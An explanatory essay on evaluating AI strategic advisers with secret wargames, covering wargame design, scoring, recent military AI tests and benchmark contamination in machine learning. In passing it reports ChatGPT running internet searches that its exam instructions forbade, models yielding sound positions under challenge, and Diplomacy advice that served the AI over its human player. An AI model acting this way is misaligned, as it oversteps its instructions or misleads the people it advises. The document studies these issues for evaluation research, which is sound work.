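# Secret wargames as tests of AI strategic advisers

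## What does it mean to hold back a wargame as a test?

A wargame is a model of a conflict or crisis in which people play the decision-makers, make choices and deal with the consequences. Two Prussian officers, a father and son, developed the modern form in the 1820s. Armed forces now use wargames to train officers and find weak points in plans, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations play them too. Some need only a few people around a table, but a US Navy logistics game in May 2022 drew over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations, according to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose auditors observed the game.

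A strategic adviser is an AI system that recommends courses of action to people who decide on military, diplomatic or crisis policy. Wargames can be used to test these systems, but a system can do well in a game its developers already know simply by being fitted to that game. One proposed remedy is to keep whole games secret and score advisers only on those.

### One turn of play

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a guide for novices and not official NATO doctrine, lists three things that every wargame needs: players who make decisions, friction that makes the decisions hard (a live opponent, scarce supplies, missing information), and consequences to which the players must respond. The handbook also requires the players to be human. It says thousands of automated runs may yield useful data, but it classifies them as simulation-assisted analysis, not as a wargame.

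Wargames are usually played in turns. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025), by Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield of the U.S. Army War College, describes a three-day classroom game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The faculty open each turn with a briefing, issuing an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters. The teams have an hour to plan their reconnaissance, and the faculty then reveal some more of the enemy's units. Each team presents its plan for half an hour and hands in a written concept of operations, usually five to ten pages, with a map. The faculty then work out what happens when the two plans meet. After the team playing China launched its assault, the resulting report described a southern landing repelled with the loss of about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades, and a partial beachhead in the north. The faculty then update the map and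 brief the teams on the new situation, which begins the next turn.

Adjudication is the step that determines the outcome of the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), distinguishes free adjudication, where umpires use their professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, where fixed rules and data decide the outcome. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire may overrule the result the rules give, and some games rely on the collective opinion of players and umpires. At the War College, the faculty adjudicated with a large language model. In this first trial they gave it no criteria for recommending an outcome, and its recommendations depended on how a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how far it brought in allies. A plan that relied heavily on alliances would presumably have done well there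 for that reason alone, so the method of adjudication can matter a good deal when scoring advice.

A game's design consists of its rules, roles, turn structure and method of adjudication. The scenario is the situation that people play within the design: the place, forces, aims and opening events. A run is one play of one scenario under one design.

### Why strategic advice has no answer key

A teacher can mark an arithmetic paper because the right answers are known beforehand. Strategic advice is harder to judge. Suppose a minister follows an adviser's recommendation to send warships through a blocked strait, and the blockade collapses within a week. It might have collapsed anyway, or sooner and more cheaply if she had sent a diplomat. Because she could take only one course, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

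That unseen outcome is the missing counterfactual, a problem wherever people act on advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bail. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe whether the arrested person would have committed a new crime if released without it. Courts hear many roughly similar cases, and the study had nearly 1,900 hearings to compare, but a government facing a blockade has only one case.

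Researchers have got around this by asking the question about simulated worlds. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS on questions of the form "how would history have been different if X had done Y?" Since nobody can re-run history, its evaluators had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game about rival civilisations. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy (one civilisation becomes a republic, or gains 500 gold), let the computer play on, and score forecasts against what then happens. This gives the question an answer, but only for Freeciv, which Lee and colleagues call simplified and stylised.

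A wargame with human players is harder to copy. A team that has played a crisis once remembers it, and a different team will choose differently even from the same starting position. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this among the method's limitations. Organisers can still play the crisis several times, sometimes with the adviser and sometimes without, and compare the results. This comparison is cruder than one between two branches of a saved game, but real policy decisions can't be rerun at all.

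### Player, examinee and adviser

AI systems can do several jobs in a wargame. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software, built at the intelligence-community investor In-Q-Tel, in which language models assist human players, act as allies or adversaries, or evaluate the outcome. For scoring, the most important distinction is whether a system acts, answers questions, or advises.

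CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and then reveal their orders at the same time. It sends its own messages and orders, and the game's result counts as its own. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, each system receives a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether one side's treasury will pass a certain sum, but nobody in the game acts on the answers.

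An adviser affects the outcome only through what people do with its advice. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned the Diplomacy-playing AI CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS, which shows a human player the orders and messages that CICERO would have sent. Playing its own seats, CICERO won eight of the study's twelve games. But people mostly ignored its advice. Newcomers to Diplomacy accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves, and experienced players accepted 6.4 per cent. Some of the advice also suited CICERO better than the person receiving it. For example, a player who wanted an alliance might be advised to make a hostile move against the intended ally.

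Acceptance rates understate the influence of advice, probably by a lot. Gu and colleagues found that advice could inform a player's choice even when the player didn't follow it. Newcomers who received advice on both moves and messages performed about as well as veterans, but message advice alone was associated with slightly worse results. Twelve games and 41 players give only a rough idea of the size of these effects, but the results show that nobody can judge an adviser's value by how well it plays on its own.

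The bail study supports the same conclusion in a setting with real stakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly showed the judge a risk-scoring instrument's recommendation or withheld it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when it was withheld and in about a quarter when it was shown. So the advice changed some decisions, but it did not significantly improve them, and the instrument on its own tended to do worse than the judge. A test of an adviser therefore has to include the people who receive the advice.

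### What a holdout set is

Machine learning developers have a standard precaution against a system learning the test. For example, the developers of a spam filter might have 10,000 emails that people have already marked as spam or genuine. They train the filter on 8,000 and lock the other 2,000 away until it is finished, then run it on those once. If it sorts 99 per cent of the training emails correctly but only 80 per cent of the others, much of what it learned was particular to the training emails, and 80 per cent is the better estimate of how well it will sort new ones. The 2,000 emails are a holdout set, which is test material that developers keep from a system, and from themselves, until scoring, and use for nothing else.

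It is less clear what to withhold from a wargame than from a set of emails, because a game has layers, and an organiser can hide one while leaving the others public. Lee and colleagues, for instance, withhold the later turns of eleven Freeciv worlds, but the rules are public and the same in all eleven. A system could know those rules thoroughly without ever having seen how these worlds turn out. That may be adequate for a test of forecasting inside Freeciv. But Lee and colleagues caution that the skill may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents, and an adviser's clients face such opponents.

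### Four levels of novelty

In an invented game, Narrow Water, the coastal state of Orrin has begun to stop merchant ships in a strait through which the island state of Sella gets its fuel. One human team plays Sella's cabinet, advised by an AI, and another plays Orrin. The game has six turns, each representing a week. Both teams write their orders in secret, and the umpires settle clashes at sea with dice and a printed table. Because of a quirk in the table, a convoy with three or more escorts almost never loses a ship. The AI adviser's developers have run Narrow Water a hundred times while tuning their system, and the adviser now recommends large convoys in nearly every situation.

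How much of a new test that adviser has in effect already seen depends on what the organisers change.

| Level | What the organisers change | What the adviser can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New run or map | Fresh dice and other players, or a redrawn strait with the minefields moved | The situation, the rules and the convoy trick |
| 2. New scenario | Sella must now evacuate its citizens by sea from a port in civil war, under the same rulebook | The rules and the convoy trick |
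| 3. New design | Four ministers and a shipping insurer bargain in real time over the blockade; a panel of umpires judges the result, with no combat table | The original designers' habits, such as a belief that firmness pays |
| 4. New design by unconnected people | A team with no ties to the first designers writes its own blockade game from scratch | Whatever most designers of such games have in common |

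The second level is a large change for human players, because the evacuation has a different purpose, different politics and a different way to go wrong. But a system that had only learned the combat table would still benefit from knowing it. The nearest official advice comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which warns against drawing false lessons from a single run and recommends several games, perhaps with different scenarios, starting conditions or players. It doesn't suggest changing the rules, which is reasonable because its concern was chance, not a participant that had rehearsed the rulebook many times. We would need evidence to know whether adding new rules makes the test much better than a new scenario alone.

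The fourth level exists because designers copy from earlier games. NATO Allied Command Transformation encourages them to borrow suitable mechanics, and suggests that beginners may do better to adapt an existing structure than to start from nothing. This is sound advice for making a playable game, but it is awkward for a secret test, because a designer who borrows the sea-combat table from Narrow Water also carries over the convoy trick.

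A holdout game has to be both unseen and different from existing games. An organiser could keep a game secret for ten years and then find that it was Narrow Water with the names changed. Original designs also fail as holdouts when someone publishes them and developers train on them.

### What the score might be

Using a wargame to produce a score goes against the guidance in wargaming handbooks. The UK Ministry of Defence describes wargames as qualitative and unlikely to suit a sponsor who needs numerical output. It also warns that too much assessment of players discourages the risk-taking that makes a game useful. Scoring the adviser instead of the players eases this last concern a little but doesn't remove it, because the organisers still base the score on the players' results.

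The simplest score is the win rate, the share of runs that the advised team wins. It suits Diplomacy, but many professional wargames have no winner. In Narrow Water, it is unclear who has won if the fuel gets through and Sella is at war.

Organisers can instead count how many objectives a player meets. NATO Allied Command Transformation's sample goals for players include keeping a leader alive until turn five and avoiding war with a particular country. Sella's cabinet might have to bring in 60 per cent of its normal fuel, lose no more than two ships and stay out of open war. This gives a finer scale than winning or losing, but organisers must decide how to weigh the objectives against each other, such as how many lost tankers would be as bad as a war.

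Umpires can give credit for a good plan that had bad luck with the dice. In a game with free adjudication, however, the same umpires decide what happens and then grade the plan, so any prejudice affects both the outcome and the grade. Players' own ratings are even weaker evidence. After a game with six human participants in April 2025, Brennan and colleagues reported an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for the experience, and three-quarters of participants said that their AI assistants had helped them or their team reach their goals. The participants may be right, but the game had no team without assistants for comparison.

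The score closest to what a client wants to know is the gain over the same human team without the adviser. This gain is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is the team's score with the adviser and *Y*(0) is its score without. We observe only one of these scores on a team's first play, so the counterfactual is missing here too. The usual solution is to assign the adviser to teams at random and subtract the average score of the teams without it from the average of those with it. If ten teams with the adviser meet 6.1 objectives on average and ten without it meet 5.2, the estimated gain is 0.9. In the bail setting, Ben-Michael and colleagues proved the stronger result that random assignment lets a researcher estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without advice, even though neither group's own error rate can be known.

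Gu and colleagues randomised more finely. In every turn they randomly assigned each player to no advice, advice on messages, advice on moves, or both, and measured the points gained or lost in that turn. This gave them 1,070 player turns from only twelve games. But the turns are not independent, because a player who took good advice in turn three starts turn four from a better position, whether or not they get advice again.

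An average gain can also hide the case that matters most. If the adviser in Narrow Water helps nine teams achieve one more objective each but talks the tenth into a war that loses it five, the average is still a gain of 0.4 objectives per team. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) call a poor decision that people can attribute to using the AI a "counterfactual miss". They argue that such misses may weigh especially heavily on those who approved the AI's use, who may gain little when the AI improves a decision beyond the better decision itself.

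## How are AI strategic advisers tested now, and is anything held back?

Researchers and military colleges ran several tests of AI systems on strategic problems in 2025 and 2026. Most measured how well a system answers questions or plays a side, and only one scored advice, in the form of written courses of action. A few organisers took steps against contamination, which occurs when a system has been trained or tuned on test material or close copies of it. None of the seven tests described here scored systems on a design that was kept entirely secret.

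### Answering questions

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of questions, with 1,208 question-and-answer pairs made from recorded games on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform where human players and AI teams compete. Some test whether a model can read the map, for example to judge which side is stronger. In others, the model sees part of an opponent's moves and must infer whether that opponent seeks or avoids risk. The remaining 364 are about what to do next.

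On those 364, elite human players scored 92.3 out of 100 and ordinary players 45.0. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.0. The models tested are well over a year old, so these gaps are little evidence of how current systems would perform.

The grading would be a problem with newer models too. Yin and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5 VL, to grade the answers about what to do, and one of the four models tested was also a Qwen 2.5 VL model. It came third, so there is no sign of gross favouritism, but a grader could still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

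Yin and colleagues don't describe keeping any questions secret. The recorded games involved players from more than 7,000 organisations and over 1,000 AI agents, so plenty of developers already knew the platform. The researchers could easily write new questions from the 400,000 recordings and keep them private. The rules would still be familiar, even though the answers would be hidden.

The US Army War College used an oral examination instead. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a pilot called MilBench, based on the examination the college's own students take after their core courses. The examiners choose three questions from a slate of 12 that students know beforehand. The student answers each for about five minutes and then faces ten minutes of follow-up questions, which the examiners improvise.

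In February and March 2026, three panels, with eight examiners in total, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a version of this exam by voice. Each system answered two or three questions from the slate without access to the course readings. All four passed. Out of a maximum of 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28.

The examiners knew they were grading AI systems, and some of their judgements are hard to reconcile. One examiner gave every system a grade in the A range, then predicted below-average to failing grades in a follow-up survey. Boyce and colleagues recommend calibrating the examiners next time and having them grade anonymous transcripts.

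The follow-up questions were the only part that nobody could have prepared for, and they seem to have been the most informative. When a second panel reused another panel's question, Claude gave nearly the same opening answer, so the repeated question revealed little new. Under follow-up questioning, all four systems tended to give way instead of defending a position. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it agreed at once. That was presumably the right response to a real error, but an adviser that gives up a sound recommendation as soon as a minister objects isn't much use. The examination wasn't designed to distinguish between admitting a real error and giving up sound advice.

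Improvised questions also have a drawback. Each system faces different ones, so a system may do worse because its examiners happened to press harder. Improvising also doesn't stop a system from looking things up. In one session, ChatGPT ran several internet searches although its instructions prohibited outside sources. The organiser of a secret game would have to block such access rather than just forbid it.

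### Playing a side

Playing a game tests something that separate questions can't, because a bad choice on one turn makes the next turn worse. In a small test of this kind, Yin and colleagues had a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu choose objectives in 16 MiaoSuan scenarios, while hand-written rules turned the objectives into plans. Averaged over two demonstration opponents, the model's win rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent depending on the scenario. In one scenario, the 50 per cent average hid a large difference between opponents, as the model won every game against the blue one and none against the red one. All 16 scenarios are available on the platform.

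*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how models behave in a conflict more than whether they win it. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for nations in conflict and chose what to attack. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. Drinkall used the same framework for conflicts set in three regions to look for regional bias.

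The study's appendices contain the crisis scenario, the full list of available actions and the prompts. Drinkall wanted others to be able to reproduce the test, which requires this material, but a developer who wanted to pass the test would need it too. The study is meant to inform decisions about AI advice, but its models chose the strikes themselves rather than advising on them. The Diplomacy study showed that how well a system plays is only a rough guide to how well it advises.

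In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) makes the most deliberate attempt to protect a game from contamination. Two players compete on a board of 13 by 7 squares. Each side mines for credits and uranium, builds units and tries to destroy the other's base, and neither can see the whole board. The players can also exchange messages, propose a ceasefire or peace, and issue ultimatums. Ricci keeps the program that runs the game private, generates a new map for each match and varies the opponents, so that no model can memorise a fixed solution. The results cover 54 matches among 15 models.

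The rules aren't secret. Every model receives them in its instructions, and Ricci has published a version of those instructions with recordings of all the matches. That version omits two tactical hints the models had during the matches, including one to scout early with a drone. A model trained on the recordings could learn a good deal about how to win. A fresh map is only the first of the four levels of novelty.

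The nuclear bomb decided 46 of the 54 matches in this game (85 per cent). Ricci changed the rules several times along the way and prefers the figure for the 36 later matches, which is 78 per cent.

The launch rules explain much about these wins. A player may launch after building a silo, collecting 25 units of uranium and finding the enemy's base. The launch stays secret until the end of the turn, when it destroys the base and ends the match, so the other player can hit back only by happening to launch on the same turn. In all 46 matches, only the winner launched. Ricci calls this pattern largely mechanical, since the losers couldn't know that a launch was under way, so it doesn't show that the models fail to understand deterrence.

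The rules probably also affect how often matches end in a nuclear win. In the earlier versions, each base could take twice as much damage, and all 18 matches ended that way. After Ricci halved the damage a base could take, tanks destroyed the base in 4 of the 36 matches. This is weak evidence, because other rules changed over the same period and the numbers are small. Still, an adviser that had learned to race for uranium would score well here for reasons that might not apply in another game, let alone in a real crisis.

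The tank victories were also quicker, at 12.3 turns on average against 18.9 for the nuclear ones. The models may have been overlooking a good strategy. Or tanks may only succeed early against weak opponents, because a match that goes on long enough ends with a launch. Fifty-four matches are too few to tell, and too few to rank the models. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but Ricci estimates its true win rate at roughly 59 to 100 per cent.

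In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University held a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about a day. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN, a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage.

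The attachés and a group of outside Russia specialists judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible, without giving it a score. They found it coherent but more measured than they would expect from the Kremlin. For example, the AI never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this restraint partly to the institute's instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe the Russian leader's temperament. The experts were therefore judging ChatGPT and those instructions together, and different instructions might have produced a more reckless Russia.

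Participants noticed that the AI's pressure on NATO sometimes looked predetermined, rising step by step whatever NATO did. This matters if organisers want to use AI opponents when scoring advisers, which would be much cheaper than finding human experts to play the role. An adviser tested against such an opponent could do well by learning its pattern, much as the adviser in Narrow Water learned the quirk in the combat table.

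Marine Corps University in the United States has planned a longer contest between people and an AI opponent. It is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors can apply to play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, using the wargaming software Command Professional Edition. The organisers say the AI adapts to the players and doesn't follow a script.

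The players will also be able to discuss their games with a language model that uses the game data to point out their strengths and weaknesses. A tournament would be a good place to test whether this advice helps, for instance by giving the tool to half the players at random. Harper mentions prizes for the best players but no plan to score the tool. The article also doesn't mention any scenarios that the organisers will keep from Strategy Robot.

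### Drafting a course of action

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing advice. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and had nine models draft a detailed course of action for each. The instructions tell the model to act as the commander, but it writes the kind of plan an adviser would give a commander. The problems are tactical, such as reopening a supply route, rather than the diplomatic and political choices a cabinet faces.

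To build each scenario, the researchers collected facts about a conflict from historical databases and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to help reconcile sources that disagreed. They arranged the material in a standard wargaming format and added a legal dilemma based on cases from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Human experts then checked the result and replaced the names of countries, places and people with general labels such as "Nation A". For long or very large wars, the researchers chose a single engagement.

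Each plan could earn up to three points for the choice of targets, three for the allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting one's own troops, and the total was converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84, and the smallest models scored around 0.2. A separate score for how often the plans complied with the laws of war ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

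In one published example, government troops are defending a palace in a capital city during a dust storm. Rebels hold a tall building that has a crowded maternity hospital right behind it and overlooks the supply road. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed broadcasting false orders on the rebels' radio frequency, warning them of a helicopter attack, and then driving tanks down the road in the confusion. The plan is fluent and addresses the hospital at length. But as Li and colleagues point out, the rebels would know that helicopters couldn't attack that way in the storm. The plan also turns 250 ordinary infantrymen into sniper teams and has them shoot at fuel cans close to the hospital.

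In a wargame, an opposing team could have exploited these mistakes, and the commander would have had to deal with the results on the next turn. Here the test ends with the plan, which three language models grade against a checklist. All three (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) are also among the nine models under test. Li and colleagues compared automated graders with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that the two agreed 89 per cent of the time on average when the graders used the experts' checklists, against 71 per cent without them. That is encouraging, but the comparison was about whether plans broke the law, and it is less clear that the graders can recognise a plan that would work.

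No human receives the advice either. A commander might reject the radio trick immediately, or like it so much that nobody checks the weather. Boyce and colleagues mention a separate War College wargame that came closer to this situation. In that game, an AI system failed to draw planners' attention to Taiwan, a critical factor. They attribute the omission to gaps in the scenario material the system had received. A checklist for grading written plans would catch an omission like this only if its writers had thought of Taiwan themselves.

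### Can real history be unseen?

Because models might remember the wars in question, Li and colleagues screened the scenarios in two ways and discarded any that failed. First, they gave models the opening of a scenario and checked whether the continuation closely matched the historical record. Second, they used a statistical method that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. The second check requires detailed information about the probabilities a model assigns to words, which the researchers could get only for the open models. They therefore didn't run it on the three closed models, which had the highest scores.

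Even a complete screening of this kind would not rule out prior knowledge of the war behind a scenario. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so no model could have seen the exact text before, but a model might have seen the same war described in different words in hundreds of other texts. The dust storm scenario, for instance, is modelled on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena, in Chad. It keeps the early February date, the rebels' 600-kilometre advance across the desert and the foreign troops holding the airport. A reader who knows the history of Chad could probably identify the battle without any names.

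Some evidence suggests that models can do this too. The closed models refused all the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to company policies on sensitive political topics. But the scenarios no longer included the countries' names, so if such a policy caused the refusals, something else in the text must have identified the conflict. Li and colleagues don't report asking the models which war each scenario was based on, which would be a simple and useful check.

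It's hard to say how much recognition would help. The scores depend on a checklist, not on whether the plan matches what the real commanders did, so knowing who won helps less than it would in a forecasting test. But historians write at length about what commanders did wrong, and an account of which targets mattered and which attacks came too late would cover much of what the checklist rewards.

Organisers could use wars that began after a model's training ended, but each new generation of models would then need new wars. They could also change the facts until the original war is unrecognisable, but they would then be inventing a scenario and would lose some of the realism of history. I think real history is still useful for testing whether a model's plans break the law, since a model that approves a strike on a hospital has failed whether or not it recognised the war. Real history is much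 less suitable as a holdout set for measuring strategic skill.

### What the organisers kept secret

| Test | What it measures | What was secret or new | What was known or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, WGSR-Bench | Answers, plus play by one agent | No secret set described | The platform and its scenarios |
| Boyce and colleagues, MilBench | Answers | Improvised follow-up questions | 12 opening questions, known to students; prompt and grading rubrics |
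| Drinkall | Play | No secret set described | Scenario, actions and prompts |
| Ricci, Age of LLM | Play | The game's code, and a new map for each match | Rules and recordings of matches |
| Wolfe, NATO Arctic wargame | Play | Some facts about the crisis, during the game | Scenario and findings, after the game |
| Harper, Mindgame | Play | Nothing announced | The software |
| Li and colleagues, WARBENCH | Advice, on paper | Real names and places | A full example and the scoring scheme; release of the test environment promised |

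The Arctic wargame may have been entirely new to ChatGPT, since the institute used an off-the-shelf model. But it wasn't a holdout, because the institute wrote both the game and the instructions for playing Russia.

Ricci withheld the most, but the secret part is the code, and a player can exploit a game's rules without seeing its code. To test models on a secret design, somebody would have to write a different game and keep its rules from the models' developers until the models had played it. The models would still need to read the rules to play, so the organisers would then have to decide whether the game could be used again.

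Most of these researchers had good reasons to publish their materials. Other people need them to check the results, and a test that nobody else can run has little influence. Boyce and colleagues posted their prompt and grading rubrics so that other military colleges could hold the same kind of examination with their own teachers and curriculum. If several colleges did so and kept their questions secret, their tests would be partly independent but share a public format. Something similar might work for wargames, with separate teams writing the games and using a shared scoring method.

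Governments may already have secret tests. Boyce and colleagues note that Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, began a partnership with the Pentagon in 2024 that covers classified applications. A classified programme could secretly hold back whole wargame designs, but then outsiders could not check how different the designs were or what the scores meant.

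## What have secret test sets in machine learning shown about contamination?

Nobody appears to have published an AI adviser's scores on a secret wargame, so evidence about how secret tests go wrong has to come from other fields. Machine learning researchers have used secret tests for years, on arithmetic, visual puzzles and advanced mathematics.

An AI model can score higher on a test than its ability warrants if it has memorised particular test items, if its training covered the type of task so densely that even a secret item is hardly new, or if its developer had privileged access to the test. Secrecy is a good defence against memorisation but a poor one against dense coverage. It prevents privileged access only if the organisers keep the test from the developer as well as from the public.

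### Memorised items

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. By 2024 the best models were scoring above 95 per cent, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the problems before. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept this new set, GSM1k, private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). A model that had memorised the old problems should do worse on the new ones.

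The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which therefore couldn't have memorised GSM8k, also did about equally well on both sets.

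Some later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, the worst by 8 per cent, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, though they may still have been trained on GSM8k. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not they were in its training data. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 per cent, solved over half of the new problems.

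Memorisation didn't fully explain the drops either. A model that has memorised a text usually assigns a high probability to its exact wording, and models that did this for GSM8k tended to have larger drops on the new problems, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8k problems, yet their scores barely fell. Math-Shepherd was among the most overfitted models, although it assigned GSM8k problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to mark each step of its working. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the marks conveyed how GSM8k solutions usually run, which can raise a model's score without it seeing a test problem. They also suggest that some developers collected training problems similar to GSM8k's, or chose the final version of a model by its GSM8k score, which can have the same effect.

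Memorisation was easier to demonstrate in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, then writes its own repair. It succeeds if the repaired code passes tests that the model hasn't seen. However, the original repairs are public, and many developers train their models on code from these projects.

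OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the bug report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

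These examples don't show how much the scores rose because of memorization, and OpenAI doesn't say how many problems the models could recite. GPT-5 could also see the original fix while it asked the questions, so it could have given hints. The researchers had another model check the clearest cases for such hints.

OpenAI's audit of the hardest problems helps show how memory helps. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected repairs that worked. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this problem included a comment that the project had probably added such a setting around version 4.1. A model with the project's history in its training data could therefore pass where a better programmer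 without that knowledge would fail. The flawed problems make up about a sixth of the full 500, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent, so much of the remaining room for improvement lay in problems where memory helped more than skill.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Leading models' scores on the public part of that test rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some of that rise is presumably real progress, but the scores alone can't show how much. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

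### Dense coverage

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to reflect a shape across a line. The designers wrote every puzzle by hand, gave each its own rule and kept some puzzles private for official scoring, so memorising the answers to public puzzles doesn't help with the private ones.

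The private puzzles are still similar to the public ones in many ways. In 2020 the winners of the first competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning and that certain kinds of transformation recur. Someone who has practised all the common transformations therefore already knows much of what is needed to solve a private puzzle.

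*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could train a model on a huge number of puzzles like those in a private test set. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same format and solve them. A program checks the solutions, the developer trains the model on the reasoning it produced, and the process repeats. After millions of puzzles, a private one is likely to be close to something the model has practised, even though nobody has leaked it. This stretches the usual meaning of contamination, because the training data contains no copy of any test item.

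The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both sets of puzzles. Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation's prompt contained the numbers but didn't mention the benchmark or the colours, yet Gemini 3 matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had met ARC material in training. It is weaker evidence of mass practice, because hundreds of these puzzles have been public since 2019 and a model could probably learn the colour code from those alone. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they can't determine whether the overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helped. Vahdati and colleagues couldn't separate better reasoning from contamination either.

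The 2025 competition gives more direct evidence that generated puzzles help. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach scores of up to 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The top entry used a small model and cost about $0.20 per puzzle. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent at $13.62 per puzzle. Generated practice was therefore not enough on its own for a small, cheap system, though it might do much more for a large one.

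To measure the effect, researchers would need something like GSM1k, such as a new set of puzzles that look quite different but are equally hard for people. Comparing the two existing sets doesn't settle the matter, because models do worse on ARC-AGI-2 but people also take about ten times as long over each puzzle. The Foundation concludes that designers should make private tasks unlike the public examples, as it tried to do with the games in ARC-AGI-3.

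### Privileged access

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians wrote them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. But OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Epoch tests, has most of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the set. The agreement also gave it the solutions, except for 50 problems where it would receive only the questions. Epoch can't share any of this material with others unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

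Many of the mathematicians didn't know about these arrangements, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them. Epoch said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was a verbal agreement. A developer could keep that promise and still benefit by focusing its training on the branches of mathematics the problems cover, or by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

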